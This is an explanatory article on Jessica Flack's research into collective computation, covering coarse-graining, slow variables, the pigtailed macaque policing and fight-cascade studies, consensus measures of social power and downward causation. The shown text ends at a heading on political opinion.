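# Jessica Flack on collective computation and on cooperation among humans and AI

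## Who Jessica Flack is and what collective computation means

Jessica C. Flack is an evolutionary biologist and a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems, in which large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts. Flack directs the institute's Collective Computation Group, which studies how cells, neurons, monkeys or people, each with limited and error-prone information, jointly arrive at outcomes that work for the group. Flack describes this as collective computation, in which interacting components turn inputs into a group-level output. The main evidence comes from monkeys, and later writing extends the ideas to human societies and AI.

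### Career

Flack earned a bachelor's degree with honours from Cornell University in 1996 and a doctorate from Emory University in 2003. According to her academic biography, her doctorate covered cognitive science, animal behaviour and evolutionary theory. Her connection with the Santa Fe Institute began at Cornell. In a 2017 interview with Quanta Magazine, *How Nature Solves Problems Through Computation*, she recalled wondering since childhood why everything seems so organised "despite so many potential conflicts of interest". Her evolution classes didn't address this question, but she found books in the library that did. Many of the people behind them had ties to the institute, so she wrote to ask for about 40 of its working papers, and someone posted them to her.

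Flack studied captive macaques for a doctorate and spent thousands of hours recording the behaviour of animal societies. Flack turned towards theory as a graduate fellow at the Santa Fe Institute, where Murray Gell-Mann, a founder of the institute and a Nobel laureate for work on the quark, was in residence. Flack then knew biology and cognitive science but little physics. According to a biography on the institute's website, Gell-Mann spent a lunch of two and a half hours explaining the history and significance of coarse-graining and renormalisation group theory. Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed facts with a few summary variables, and renormalisation group theory is a body of methods for working out how the description of a physical system changes at larger scales. Coarse-graining later became the link between the animal data and a general theory, because a monkey that remembers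 who usually wins, and forgets the individual fights, is summarising much as a physicist does.

After postdoctoral fellowships and some years on the Santa Fe faculty, Flack left in 2011 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison and built up its Center for Complexity and Collective Computation. Flack's own biographies use the title "founding director", while the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of Flack's return uses "co-director". The centre moved to New Mexico with Flack and became the present group.

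### Behaviour, intelligence and computation

Flack spoke at two workshops on intelligence that the Santa Fe Institute held in 2021. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), the report on the March workshop, summarises a distinction between three easily confused lines of research. Work on collective behaviour, which the report calls "collective pattern formation", deals with any pattern that arises from the interactions of many components, useful or not. Collective intelligence is narrower, because the result has to be adaptive or solve a problem for the group. Research on collective computation examines how the components got from inputs to output.

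If every bird in a flock copies the heading of its nearest neighbours, they all fly the same way within seconds. This is only collective behaviour, because nothing in the description makes that direction worth taking. An ant colony that needs a new home might send scouts to inspect different cavities. Each scout recruits nestmates to the cavity it has found, and the colony ends up in a dry one that it can defend. That outcome solves a problem, so it counts as collective intelligence. The process that turned the scouts' separate inspections into one choice is collective computation.

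Both animals are simplified here, and real flocks often do more than synchronise. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) lists nest choice by ants among the standard cases of groups outdoing individuals, but it also describes pigeon flocks that find their way home more efficiently than a lone pigeon.

Collective computation does not always produce an intelligent result. The colony might go through the same recruiting process but settle in a damp cavity because the first scouts happened to find that one. In discussion at the August workshop, Flack said that collective computation is a component of collective intelligence but does not always amount to it, and that the framework can equally be a tool for studying "collective stupidity" (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021, *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*). Flack is mainly interested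 in the overlap between computation and intelligence, meaning the mechanisms by which groups reach adaptive results.

Flack argued in March that a researcher has to specify seven elements to describe such a mechanism rigorously. The right-hand column applies them to the imagined colony.

| Element | What it specifies | In the colony |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The variables that the surroundings fix | Which cavities exist, how far away and how dry they are |
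| Input | The variables to which the system can respond | The features that scouts can sense in the cavities they reach |
| Output | The behaviour of the group in aggregate | The colony moves into one cavity |
| Task | The problem that this behaviour solves | Finding a good enough home before exposure does too much harm |
| Circuit | The components and their organisation | The scouts, and who meets and recruits whom |
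| Algorithm | The process by which the components reach a solution | Scouts recruit harder for better cavities, so traffic builds up there |
| Termination criteria | How the system determines that it has a solution | The move begins once enough ants are in one cavity |

Separating environment from input matters because errors can arise when the two differ. A cavity that floods only in heavy rain is a bad home, but scouts can't detect this on a dry day. The termination criterion involves a trade-off, since a low threshold allows a fast decision but lets a few lucky early finds determine it, while a high one takes longer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that when a group has high-quality information, its members set higher thresholds of this kind (quorums) and the group decides more accurately. For the synchronising flock, a researcher could easily identify the circuit and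 the algorithm but would find no task.

Field data can supply some of the elements. In *Collective Computation in Animal Fission-Fusion Dynamics* (2020), Ramos-Fernandez, Smith Aguilar and colleagues, including Flack, studied 47 spider monkeys in Yucatán that repeatedly split into foraging parties and merge again. The output was the distribution of party sizes, which the researchers compared with the abundance of fruit. They concluded that the monkeys can compute party sizes that make efficient use of short-lived food sources. But artificially tuned circuits fitted the food supply better than the monkeys' actual parties did, which the researchers attributed to measurement error, constraint and a lag in adaptation.

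### Coarse-graining and slow variables

Flack's usual example of coarse-graining is temperature. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own speed and direction. A thermometer replaces all of that with one number. In a simple gas the number is proportional to the molecules' average kinetic energy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m\langle v^2\rangle = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$$

Here *m* is the mass of a molecule, ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. The temperature is a better guide to what the gas will do next than the speed of any one molecule.

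According to Flack (2017), this kind of summary has two properties. It is "lossy but true", meaning that it discards detail but adds nothing that wasn't already there. It also integrates over the components, as an average does. *Coarse-Graining*, her short essay for general readers, loosely describes temperature as average speed. Such a summary provides the basis for an effective theory, a model that predicts how a system behaves without specifying all the underlying causes.

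A slow variable is a summary feature that changes more slowly than the events it summarises, so components can use it to predict. Air molecules in a room collide billions of times a second, while the temperature drifts over minutes. In the ant colony, individuals constantly enter and leave a cavity, but the number inside changes gradually, so sensing the crowd gives a scout a steadier guide than meeting one ant. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, adds that the variable must be slow compared with both the behaviour that produces it and the computation that components use to estimate it. Otherwise the estimate would be out of date by the time components could act on it.

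In physics, the scientist normally does the coarse-graining. Flack asks whether organisms do it too, a process called endogenous coarse-graining in the 2017 papers. An animal that summarises can save memory by forgetting the details, and it can pick out regularities that passing fluctuations would hide. Flack concedes that such summaries are unlikely to be "true" in the physicist's strict sense, since organisms process information imperfectly. When organisms adjust their behaviour to the summaries anyway, the group's properties begin to influence its members, which Flack studies in work on downward causation.

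### The central question

On its website, Flack's group at the Santa Fe Institute asks how the noisy strategies and decision rules of differing actors combine to produce function at the collective level. "Noisy" means that signals and responses contain errors. Flack also calls the actors subjective, because each has its own partial sample of the world and its own limited capacity to work with. Their interests overlap only in part. According to the group, physical systems produce order by minimising energy, whereas living systems also process information and can therefore get things wrong. The group proposes that living systems overcome this problem by computing collectively.

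Flack divides the process into two phases. Components first gather information more or less independently and then pool it. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Flack illustrates this with a study, led by her colleague Bryan Daniels, of neurons in macaques that had to judge whether dots on a screen were moving left or right. Early on, the activity of a few neurons already strongly favored one direction, but predicting the monkey's choice well required measuring many neurons. As the decision approached, their activity converged until each neuron alone predicted the choice as well as it could.

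Part of the benefit of pooling is statistical. If *n* individuals make estimates with error variance σ², and their errors are independent, the average has variance σ²/*n*, a relation that Pilgrim and colleagues use for the wisdom of crowds. Averaging the estimates of a hundred independent scouts would cut the typical error to a tenth of a single scout's. But if the errors of every pair of scouts have correlation ρ, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many scouts there are, so scouts that copy one another's mistakes add little. Flack calls the gain from averaging a "somewhat trivial" insight. On this view, the interesting questions are whether contributions simply add up, how much they duplicate each other, and how easily bias or gaming can distort the result.

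Averaging does not help when members' interests conflict. A member that saves effort by not watching for predators leaves the group with less information to pool, and Pilgrim and colleagues cite evidence that selfish groups detect predators less often than cooperative ones. Some collectives avoid this problem because members cannot benefit without contributing. A pigeon that flies with the flock, for example, necessarily adds its own sense of direction. In other collectives, something else has to keep the members' information usable. Flack's macaque studies examine one candidate, the signals a weaker animal uses to concede to a stronger one.

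A group can also agree on something false. According to the summary of Flack's public lecture *Collective Computation*, on Complexity Explorer, the parts together sometimes recover the truth about the world and sometimes construct a reality that "takes on a life and meaning of its own". Elsewhere, Flack gives the example of a share price, which is loosely tied to what a firm is worth and is partly a product of the traders' own behaviour. So the order Flack wants to explain is primarily order that members can use to make predictions, and its accuracy has to be checked separately.

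### Is "computation" only a metaphor?

Flack appears to mean "computation" literally. According to the same lecture summary, nature invented the first computers, and the theory of computation should broaden to include them. Flack acknowledges a difference from computer science, where somebody writes a program that has to produce a desired output. Nobody writes an ant colony's program. The colony produces an output that may or may not suit the environment, and evolution or learning refines the process. But without a programmer, it is unclear who or what decides which events are the input and which are the output.

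*A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* (2024) calls computation a "metaphor" that is canonical throughout the field, criticizes its use for often relying on researchers' intuition rather than objective measurement, and proposes a more relaxed definition. David Wolpert, Flack's colleague at Santa Fe, and Korbel make a sharper form of the objection in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025). A laptop's designers decide in advance which physical states stand for which logical values, an assignment Wolpert and Korbel call a decoding map. No such map exists beforehand for a brain or an insect colony, so the scientist has to infer or impose one.

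Their argument starts with a physical system that can imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program *p* on any data *x*. Some of the system's states stand for pairs (*p*, *x*), and others stand for the results *p*(*x*). If we consider only the starting states that encode one particular program, the system computes only that program. Since there are infinitely many programs, the same system performs infinitely many computations, depending on how we decode its states. Systems that are not universal usually allow many readings too. One could describe the ants as computing which cavity is driest, which is nearest, or whether the number of ants indoors is odd.

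Wolpert and Korbel offer a framework for finding all the computations that a system implements, and they do not conclude that natural computation is an illusion. Korbel told the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, that an explicit mapping makes it possible to state what a system actually computes.

Flack's closest answer to this version of the objection is in a paper that predates it, *Capturing collective conflict dynamics with sparse social circuits* (Lee, Daniels and colleagues, 2014), which she co-authored. The paper sets conditions for calling a group-level property the output of a computation. The property's possible values must have functional consequences for the group or its members. It must result from a distributed, coordinated sequence of interactions in which the components follow strategies. It must also settle to a stable value within a biologically relevant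 time.

These conditions rule out some arbitrary readings. They exclude whether the number of ants indoors is odd, which makes no difference to any ant, but they allow the choice of cavity. They would also exclude turbulent water, which Wolpert and Korbel mention among the natural systems that people view as computing, because it has no strategies. But more than one reading can meet the conditions. "The driest cavity" and "the nearest cavity" both matter to the colony, and only experiments that vary dryness and distance separately could distinguish them. The conditions also define outputs more fully than inputs, and Flack and her collaborators have not used "input" consistently. In 2014 it meant the components that carry out the strategies, in the spider monkey paper it meant the strategies themselves, and in the 2021 list it meant the variables to which the system can respond.

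Lee and colleagues present the computational description as complementary to the more common approach through dynamical systems and pattern formation, a more modest position than the lecture's. On this view, the description's value depends on what it helps researchers find. Wolpert and Korbel suggest measuring at least the collective part by cutting all communication between the components in a model of the system and seeing how much the dynamics change. If the ants could not recruit one another, the scouts would presumably end up scattered over several cavities. The size of the change would indicate how much the outcome depends on interaction but, as Wolpert and Korbel note, not what the colony is computing.

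## How monkey fights were used to infer strategies and social power

Most of the evidence behind Flack's account comes from one captive group of monkeys. From June to October 1998, Flack observed 84 pigtailed macaques (*Macaca nemestrina*), 48 of them socially mature, at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in Georgia. Pigtailed macaques fight often, and their fights regularly draw in animals that were not in the original fight. Flack and her colleagues first used the group to study what limits this conflict, then what makes one fight lead to another, and finally how the animals come to agree on who is powerful.

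### Removing the monkeys that police

Some macaques break up other animals' fights without taking sides, which primatologists call policing. In this group, three of the four adult males did most of the policing. Flack, Girvan and colleagues removed those three males for ten hours at a time, on randomly chosen days every two weeks, and reported the results in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (2006). They watched the group for 78 hours without the three males and for 156 hours on ordinary days. Every 15 minutes they noted which animals were grooming, playing, sitting in contact or sitting within arm's reach of each other, and drew a social network for each activity.

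Removing three monkeys changes a network even if the others behave the same, because every animal that groomed one of them loses a partner. To allow for this, the researchers deleted the three males from the ordinary-day data and compared the result with the networks from the removal days. Any remaining difference had to come from chance or from changes in the other monkeys' behaviour.

The remaining monkeys had fewer grooming partners (P = 0.009) and fewer play partners (P = 0.027) than deletion alone would predict. They also sat closer to friends of their friends, so the network of neighbours became more cliquish (P = 0.03). The team's earlier analysis of the removals had found more aggression and less reconciliation. But the number of contact-sitting partners did not detectably change, and the number of neighbours within arm's reach rose if anything (P = 0.051). The paper's abstract describes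 all four networks as smaller, less diverse and less integrated, which goes further than the results for the individual networks support.

To check whether removing any monkey would upset the group, the team removed a low-ranking female and saw no comparable effect. They also kept the removals short so that the others wouldn't compete for the vacant ranks, and found no sign that they did. Flack told Scientific American that they couldn't remove the dominant female, who sometimes polices too, without disrupting the whole social structure.

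One low-ranking female is a weak comparison for three large males, though, and the group had no second set of adult males to test.

Flack and colleagues reply that the three males received no unusual amount of grooming and did not link otherwise separate cliques, so conflict management was the most distinctive thing they did. That makes policing the most likely explanation, although removing the males also removed everything else they did.

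### From a list of fights to a decision rule

Policing limits fights that have already begun, but it doesn't explain why a monkey gets into one. Biologists usually study that question with game theory, which starts from payoffs. In the textbook Hawk–Dove model, two animals contest a resource worth *V*, and losing an escalated fight reduces an animal's payoff by *K*. If *K* is larger than *V*, the stable outcome is for a share *V*/*K* of the population to fight. Each animal's best choice depends on what the others do. *Half a century of evolutionary games* (Li Richter and Lehtonen, 2023) describes this as the central idea of the field. According to the recollections in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, two of the field's founders, John Maynard Smith and George Price, worried about how well such models applied to real animals. For the macaques, nobody knew *V* or *K*,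 and a single fight could involve a dozen animals.

In *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict* (2010), DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack applied inductive game theory to a record of 1,096 monkey fights over 158 hours. This method uses data on individuals' interactions to infer their decision rules, without assuming payoffs in advance. The median fight had three participants and the largest had 36. For the main analysis, the researchers kept only the order of the fights and the names of the animals in each.

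The size of one fight did not predict the size of the next, but the names did carry information. To measure how much the presence of monkeys A and B in one fight changes the chance that C appears in the next, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta P = \frac{x - s}{f}$$

Here *f* is the number of fights that included both A and B, *x* is the number of those after which C appeared in the next fight, and *s* is the value of *x* expected if the order of fights doesn't matter. To estimate *s*, a computer shuffled the sequence of fights many times, keeping the same monkeys in each fight, and averaged the results. A monkey that fights a lot still fights a lot in the shuffled data, so frequent fighting alone can't produce a positive Δ*P*.

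A rule about single animals cannot capture a response to a combination of animals. Suppose that C appears in 20% of all fights. A takes part in 100 fights, and C appears in the next fight after 20 of them, as chance predicts. The same is true of B, so looking at A or B separately reveals no effect on C. But A and B fight together in 20 of those fights, and C appears in the next fight after 12 of them. Chance predicts 4, so Δ*P* is (12 − 4)/20, or 0.4. After the 80 fights that include A without B, C appears only 8 times, or 10% of the time.

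In the real data, 296 of the 2,304 possible links from one monkey to another passed the test for a positive effect, compared with an average of 212 in shuffled data. The excess is significant (p < 0.001), but many of the individual links are probably noise.

The researchers then turned these measurements into candidate rules. The notation C(*n*, *m*) means that *m* monkeys decide together whether to fight, based on the presence of *n* particular monkeys in the previous fight. Each rule had two versions, OR and AND. Under OR, one recommendation to join is enough. Under AND, every relevant pair or individual in the previous fight has to recommend joining. If two pairs in the last fight each have a 0.4 chance of recommending that monkey C join, C joins with probability 0.64 under OR (1 − 0.6²) and 0.16 under AND (0.4²). The difference grows with the size of the previous fight, because a larger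 fight contains many more pairs, and under OR each pair is another chance for C to join.

DeDeo and colleagues simulated each rule, using the measured Δ*P* values as the probabilities. Each run began with a fight between a random pair and continued until no more fights followed. They call this sequence of fights a cascade.

| Rule | Who responds to what | Temperament | Average largest fight in a cascade | Average number of fights in a cascade |
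|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(1,1) | One monkey responds to one monkey | OR | 2.03 | 1.15 |
| C(1,1) | One monkey responds to one monkey | AND | 2.02 | 1.10 |
| C(1,2) | Two monkeys jointly respond to one | OR | about 40 | far over 100 |
| C(1,2) | Two monkeys jointly respond to one | AND | 19.9 | 108 |
| C(2,1) | One monkey responds to a pair | OR | 5.59 | 3.73 |
| C(2,1) | One monkey responds to a pair | AND | 2.89 | 2.12 |

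Only C(2,1) with AND reproduced the real distribution of fight sizes, although there were slightly more real fights with ten or more participants than it produced. The one-to-one rules produced almost no large fights, and the remaining rules produced too many. The researchers concluded that the basic unit of these conflicts is the triad, in which one monkey responds to a pair.

This rule's success could look better than it is because the rule has 54,144 adjustable numbers, while C(1,1) has 2,304, and a model with more numbers can fit noise. By a rough calculation, the researchers estimated that only about 2,000 of them matter. A standard penalty for complexity then came to about 4,000, far below the rule's advantage in log-likelihood of about 80,000. They also scrambled which probabilities belonged to which monkeys. Across five kinds of measurement, the original rule's predictions correlated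 with the data at 0.37 to 0.80, while the fully scrambled version's correlations were at most 0.20. The monkeys' identities therefore matter, but the exact probabilities matter less, since a version in which monkeys only "join", "strongly join", "avoid", "strongly avoid" or don't care did nearly as well.

A harder problem is that the rule may not describe decisions at all. The analysis counted everyone in a fight as a participant, including victims and bystanders who approached without showing aggression. C might appear after A and B fight because C chose to get involved, or because A bit C. A follow-up, *Evidence of strategic periodicities in collective conflict dynamics* (2011), likewise did not distinguish starting a fight from joining one. The method establishes a pattern in who fights after whom, but inferring a strategy from that pattern requires further evidence about the animals'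 behaviour.

### How the group computes power

The triadic rule fitted the most and least powerful monkeys worst, which suggests that power affects how an animal fights. Flack defines power as how much the group agrees that an individual can use force successfully. Power need not match body size, or even fighting ability, because it depends on what the others have learned.

The process starts with pairs. A monkey that keeps losing to the same opponent begins to bare its teeth silently at that opponent in peaceful moments, such as when the two pass each other. Flack (2012), in *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems*, interprets this display as agreement to be subordinate and to yield in future conflicts. Pairs that use the signal in peaceful moments groom each other more and fight less than pairs that use it only during fights. They still fight occasionally,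 which gives the weaker animal a way to reverse the relationship.

The signal also changes less often than the outcomes of the fights behind it. Among 761 pairs that fought, the outcome changed from one fight to the next 292 times. Among 704 pairs that exchanged peaceful signals, the direction reversed only twice. Flack estimates that signals change about 165 times more slowly than fight outcomes, although the counts per pair give a ratio nearer 135. Both figures depend on just two signal reversals, seen during four months that the researchers describe as stable because no reversal changed an animal's power score. Signals might change much faster in a group whose hierarchy is breaking down.

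The signals from all the pairs together form a network, and power is a summary of it. One formula, which Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2013), in *A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State*, call Shannon consensus, multiplies the number of signals a monkey receives by a measure of how evenly they come from different senders:

$$\Pi_i = R_i H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}$$

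*R*ᵢ is the number of signals that monkey *i* receives, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of them that come from monkey *j*. If a monkey receives 12 signals, all from one sender, *H* and the power score are both zero. If it receives 12 signals, three from each of four senders, *H* is 2 bits and the score is 24. The second score is higher because the signals come from several monkeys, which is closer to a consensus.

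Brush and colleagues compared seven such formulas. They tested how well each predicted how often fighters asked a third-party monkey for support, how much aggression that monkey used and how much it received in return. The best formula multiplied the number of signals by the number of senders, and explained 92% of the variation. Shannon consensus explained 91%. Eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to signals from animals that themselves receive many, explained 90%. Counting senders alone explained 45%.

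Differences of one or two percentage points are too small to show which of these calculations the monkeys perform, if any. So the researchers also reassigned all of one monkey's signals to a single partner, to test how easily one sender could distort each score. Shannon consensus dropped sharply, as a measure of agreement should, while the monkeys' ranking by eigenvector centrality barely changed. This is a reason for researchers to prefer Shannon consensus, but a cruder measure might be enough for a monkey. Brush and colleagues leave open which shortcuts the animals use to estimate their standing.

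They also tried the formulas on collaborations between physicists and on links between yeast genes. Only eigenvector centrality predicted which physicists won grants, perhaps because a collaborator's collaborators can help with funding when direct collaborators must recuse themselves. In yeast, several formulas helped predict which genes were essential. The relationships were much weaker than in the monkeys, whose signals communicate power directly rather than serving as a proxy for it.

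### Why conflicting interests can improve the result

Each monkey would rather be dominant than subordinate, so the two members of a pair want opposite outcomes. Brush, Krakauer and Flack argue in *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* (2018) that this conflict can improve the information that the group pools rather than corrupt it.

The researchers adapted the leaky integrator, a model that neuroscientists use for decisions in the brain. Evidence builds up with experience and gradually leaks away, and a decision follows when the total crosses a threshold. Here, each monkey in a pair accumulates evidence about which of them is the better fighter until one concedes. The model then combines these decisions into a power structure. The researchers measured the structure's accuracy by mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the structure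 reduces uncertainty about the monkeys' true fighting abilities.

A simpler calculation, which is not the paper's own model, shows why reluctance to concede can help. Suppose that A wins a proportion *p* of its fights with B, and that each concedes once it is *k* losses behind. The chance that the weaker monkey is the one to concede is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If monkey A wins 55% of its fights with monkey B and each gives in after one loss, B, the weaker monkey, concedes only 55% of the time. If they hold out until one has lost five more fights than the other, B concedes 73% of the time, and with a margin of ten, 88%. Holding out longer gives the monkeys more evidence about which is stronger, but it raises the average number of fights from 1 to 23 and then to 76.

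The 2018 model also includes a penalty for waiting, and changing that penalty produces different power structures. According to a Santa Fe Institute release, *How living systems compute solutions to problems* (2018), changing how aggressively the animals fight can alter how many of them become disproportionately powerful. An accurate power structure benefits even the losers, because they can use it to see which animals would make good allies.

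This is better understood as a result about a model built on monkey data, although International Business Times reported it as a discovery about how monkeys make decisions. Nobody made real macaques more or less stubborn and measured whether their signals became more accurate, and outside a model there is no list of true fighting abilities to check those signals against. The abstract also claims only that conflicts of interest "can" improve accuracy. If holding out causes enough injuries, a quick and less accurate settlement could be better for everyone.

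### One group, in captivity

The policing experiment, the fight analysis, the test of consensus formulas and the later *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system* all use data from the same 1998 group, so they support each other less than studies of separate groups would. If that group had an unusual hierarchy or an unusual set of males, the findings of all these papers would be affected.

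Captivity matters most for the claim that memory of past fights, rather than immediate competition for resources, drives conflict. Keepers fed the group before observations began and once during them. *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems*, a related study, reports that water and leftover chow were available throughout observation. Animals with food constantly in reach have little reason to fight over it, so the data can't show how much hungry wild macaques would fight over food. DeDeo and colleagues expect memory to matter in the wild too, but they expect ecological stress to make the signal noisier. They also note that the group's mix of ages and sexes resembled a wild one, and that keepers regularly removed young males to imitate their natural departure.

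Apart from the removals, the evidence is observational, and a simpler process might produce the same patterns. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez (2012), in *An Individual-Oriented Model on the Emergence of Support in Fights*, simulated animals that avoid risky attacks, become more likely to win after winning, and join fights that happen nearby. These animals supported each other in patterns that looked like sophisticated alliances, without any sophisticated reasoning. Location could similarly mislead the fight analysis. If A, B and C spend an hour in the same corner of the compound, they will tend to appear in successive fights whether or not C is keeping track of the others. Shuffling the fights would not remove this effect, and the analysis did not include the animals' locations.

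Macaques could plausibly respond to a pair, as the triadic account requires. The Transmitter reports that they can infer social standing from videos of other monkeys, and that cells in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, carry information about how the animals on screen relate to others. To find out whether macaques respond to pairs during fights, researchers would need to record positions as well as names, or stage encounters and see who reacts.

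Studies of other groups have tested related parts of the theory. *Social power, conflict policing, and the role of subordination signals* (2016) examined whether signal networks in seven captive groups of rhesus macaques could be a source of the power that policing requires. Ramos-Fernandez and colleagues applied collective computation to spider monkeys, but they studied the size of foraging parties, not fights. Neither study repeated the 2010 analysis on a second group of pigtailed macaques, which would be the most direct check on the triadic rule.

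## Coarse-graining, downward causation and what counts as an individual

Once a group of macaques has settled who is powerful, each monkey can treat the hierarchy as part of its surroundings and behave accordingly. In *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, Flack argues that this is downward causation, in which a group-level property influences the behaviour of the group's own components. It seems common in everyday life, where governments pass laws and drivers stop at stop signs. Critics object that a group-level property is only a pattern in what the components do, with no material existence of its own and no agency, so it can't cause anything. Flack notes that this criticism has a "turtles all the way down" problem, presumably because the components are themselves patterns in something smaller.

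### From fluctuating events to a cause

Flack's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Single events fluctuate too much to be a good guide to the future. A strong monkey sometimes loses a fight.
2. Components therefore estimate regularities by summarising many events.
3. Together, their summaries produce a group-level property that changes more slowly than the events, and the components' estimates of it converge.
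4. Components adjust their behaviour to these estimates, which Flack calls tuning.
5. The group-level property is therefore among the causes of what the components do.

The macaques summarise information twice. They condense past fights into signals, and each monkey then estimates its own power from the signals it receives. The evidence that monkeys tune their behaviour to these summaries is clearest in pairs. Monkeys that have signalled to a stronger animal spend more time near it than they would without the signal, and the signal also predicts that the stronger animal will tolerate them around resources. Flack is more tentative about the whole group, writing that individuals "appear to roughly track" how many signals they receive and from whom.

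Several things help the estimates converge. Monkeys that have all fought one another have similar evidence, and they can learn by watching. Large differences in fighting ability are easier to detect, and mistakes about them are harmful.

Flack distinguishes two strengths of downward causation. In the weak form, "apparent downward causation", at least some components tune their behaviour to an estimate of a group-level property, even if the estimates are wrong or disagree. In the strong form, "effective downward causation", the property predicts the system's future and withstands small disturbances, nearly all components use it, and their estimates largely agree. As the estimates converge, mutual information between the property and individual behaviour should rise. The components can still respond differently. For example, two macaques might agree that a male is powerful, but one seeks his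 support while the other keeps away.

A group-level property can guide behaviour even if it is a poor summary. People adapt to a social institution that is very hard to change, whether or not it still reflects the conditions that produced it. Flack expects such a system to fail eventually, but failure may take longer if the institution changes very slowly.

### Who makes the summary

The argument only works for summaries that the components themselves use. A primatologist can calculate the average size of a fight, but the monkeys may not respond to that number. Temperature isn't a summary that gas molecules use either, because each molecule responds to the molecules that hit it without estimating the average.

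A formula that predicts monkeys' behaviour well may still be only the scientist's summary. Flack's group tries to reduce this risk by considering only rules that the animals could plausibly follow, given their memory and the errors they make. Walter Fontana and colleagues set a similar requirement in molecular biology. Proteins can combine in too many ways to list, so they keep only the patterns that the cell's own reactions distinguish. Flack accepts this as coarse-graining by the system, but says it is not yet clear whether it tells us anything about downward causation.

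### Nested levels and the hourglass

In *Life's Information Hierarchy* (2014, reprinted in David Krakauer's anthology *Worlds Hidden in Plain Sight*), Flack describes biological hierarchy as summaries built on other summaries, whereas biologists usually picture it as things inside larger things, such as cells in tissues and tissues in bodies. Cells use RNA copies of their genes as templates for making proteins. A protein can outlast the RNA it was made from, and Flack treats it as the summed output of that process. A cell lasts longer than its proteins and depends on their combined output. In her account, a new level of organisation exists when components rely more on a slowly changing summary than on momentary events, and when their estimates of that summary largely agree.

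Slow variables also make it easier to try new things. Many different RNA sequences fold into the same shape, for example, so a sequence can change over generations while the shape, and presumably its function, stays the same. But a variable can also be too slow. The macaques' power structure would stop reflecting who can win fights if it changed too slowly, although learning it wouldn't be worth the effort if it changed too quickly. Flack leaves open what the best rate is and whether living systems get close to it.

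The molecular examples support less of the argument than the monkey examples do. A monkey can plausibly estimate its standing and act on the estimate, but it is less clear what would do the estimating when a protein outlasts its RNA.

Flack later developed the idea into a theory of emergence, the appearance of large-scale properties that the parts don't have individually. In *Complexity begets complexity*, the abstract of a keynote talk, she points out that real components, such as cells and whole organisms, are already complicated. Popular accounts of emergence often start instead from simple rules, as in Conway's Game of Life, a computer simulation in which squares on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, and elaborate patterns follow. In Flack's theory, simplicity arises when the complicated components compress this detail into a few regularities, and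 novelty follows when they act on those regularities. She calls this the Hourglass Theory, a name that suggests a shape wide at the bottom, narrow in the middle and wide again at the top.

The macaques are an example of this. Their many fights are compressed into a stable and very unequal distribution of power, which lets the strongest monkeys break up fights without being challenged. Policing would otherwise be too risky, so the compression has made a new function possible.

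*Hourglass Emergence* (Flack, 2022), the abstract of another talk, adds a "preliminary" concept called channel switching. It is meant to describe a change from causation between small and large scales to causation between large-scale properties. An example might be the point at which unequal power makes policing possible regardless of which fights produced the inequality. Both abstracts outline ideas without testing them, so hourglass emergence is still closer to a research programme than a finding.

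### Does the group-level property add anything?

When a monkey backs away from a powerful male, it moves because its brain holds a memory of past fights and signals. This explanation seems complete without the power structure of the whole group. If the individuals' own estimates fully cause their behavior, the group-level property adds nothing.

A post on the physicist Sean Carroll's blog, *Downward Causation* (2011), calls the concept "misguided/unhelpful", though the writer concedes that the subject is outside their field. Physicists can describe a box of gas as a fluid with a pressure or as a collection of atoms, and both descriptions refer to the same thing. On this view, saying that the fluid acts on its atoms would count the same thing twice.

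Flack replies that the components tune to patterns they perceive and so are "doing the work". This answers the charge that downward causation requires a mysterious extra force, but not the charge of redundancy, because Flack agrees that the components do everything. She was more cautious in her 2014 essay, where she referred only to the "appearance of downward causation" and warned that greater predictability can look like downward causation until someone carefully analyses the underlying mechanisms.

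A better defence would be to ask what happens if somebody changes the group-level property. Many different histories of fights could give a male the same power score. If the other monkeys would treat him the same way after any of those histories, his score explains their behaviour better than a list of particular fights. Flack moves towards this defence by requiring that the property predict the system's future, but she explicitly leaves aside whether her concept meets strict definitions of causality. The Santa Fe Institute therefore oversold the paper by headlining its press release *New paper answers causation conundrum* (2017).

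This defence works better for strong downward causation than for weak. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day because of a mistaken forecast is responding to the forecast, not to rain. Likewise, a monkey that badly misjudges its own power is responding to its estimate. Flack's weak form allows such errors, so in some cases that meet the definition, the real hierarchy might have no influence. In the strong form, a change in the hierarchy would change nearly everyone's estimate and therefore their behaviour.

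The choice of group-level property also matters. Shannon consensus, one of the formulas for power, uses only the signals that a monkey receives, so the score describes that monkey's own experience as much as it describes the group. The shape of the whole distribution of power is a better candidate, because it determines whether any animal is powerful enough to police. The experiment that removed three policing males can't settle the matter, because it removed the animals along with their power.

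The wider debate about emergence is also unresolved. In announcing an April 2025 meeting, *The Emergence of Complexity and the Complexity of Emergence*, the Santa Fe Institute reported "relatively limited progress and consensus" on how emergence might be put to use. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, proposes a way to distinguish the scales of a system that contribute irreducibly to its causal workings from those that merely compress its description.

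### A model of political opinion

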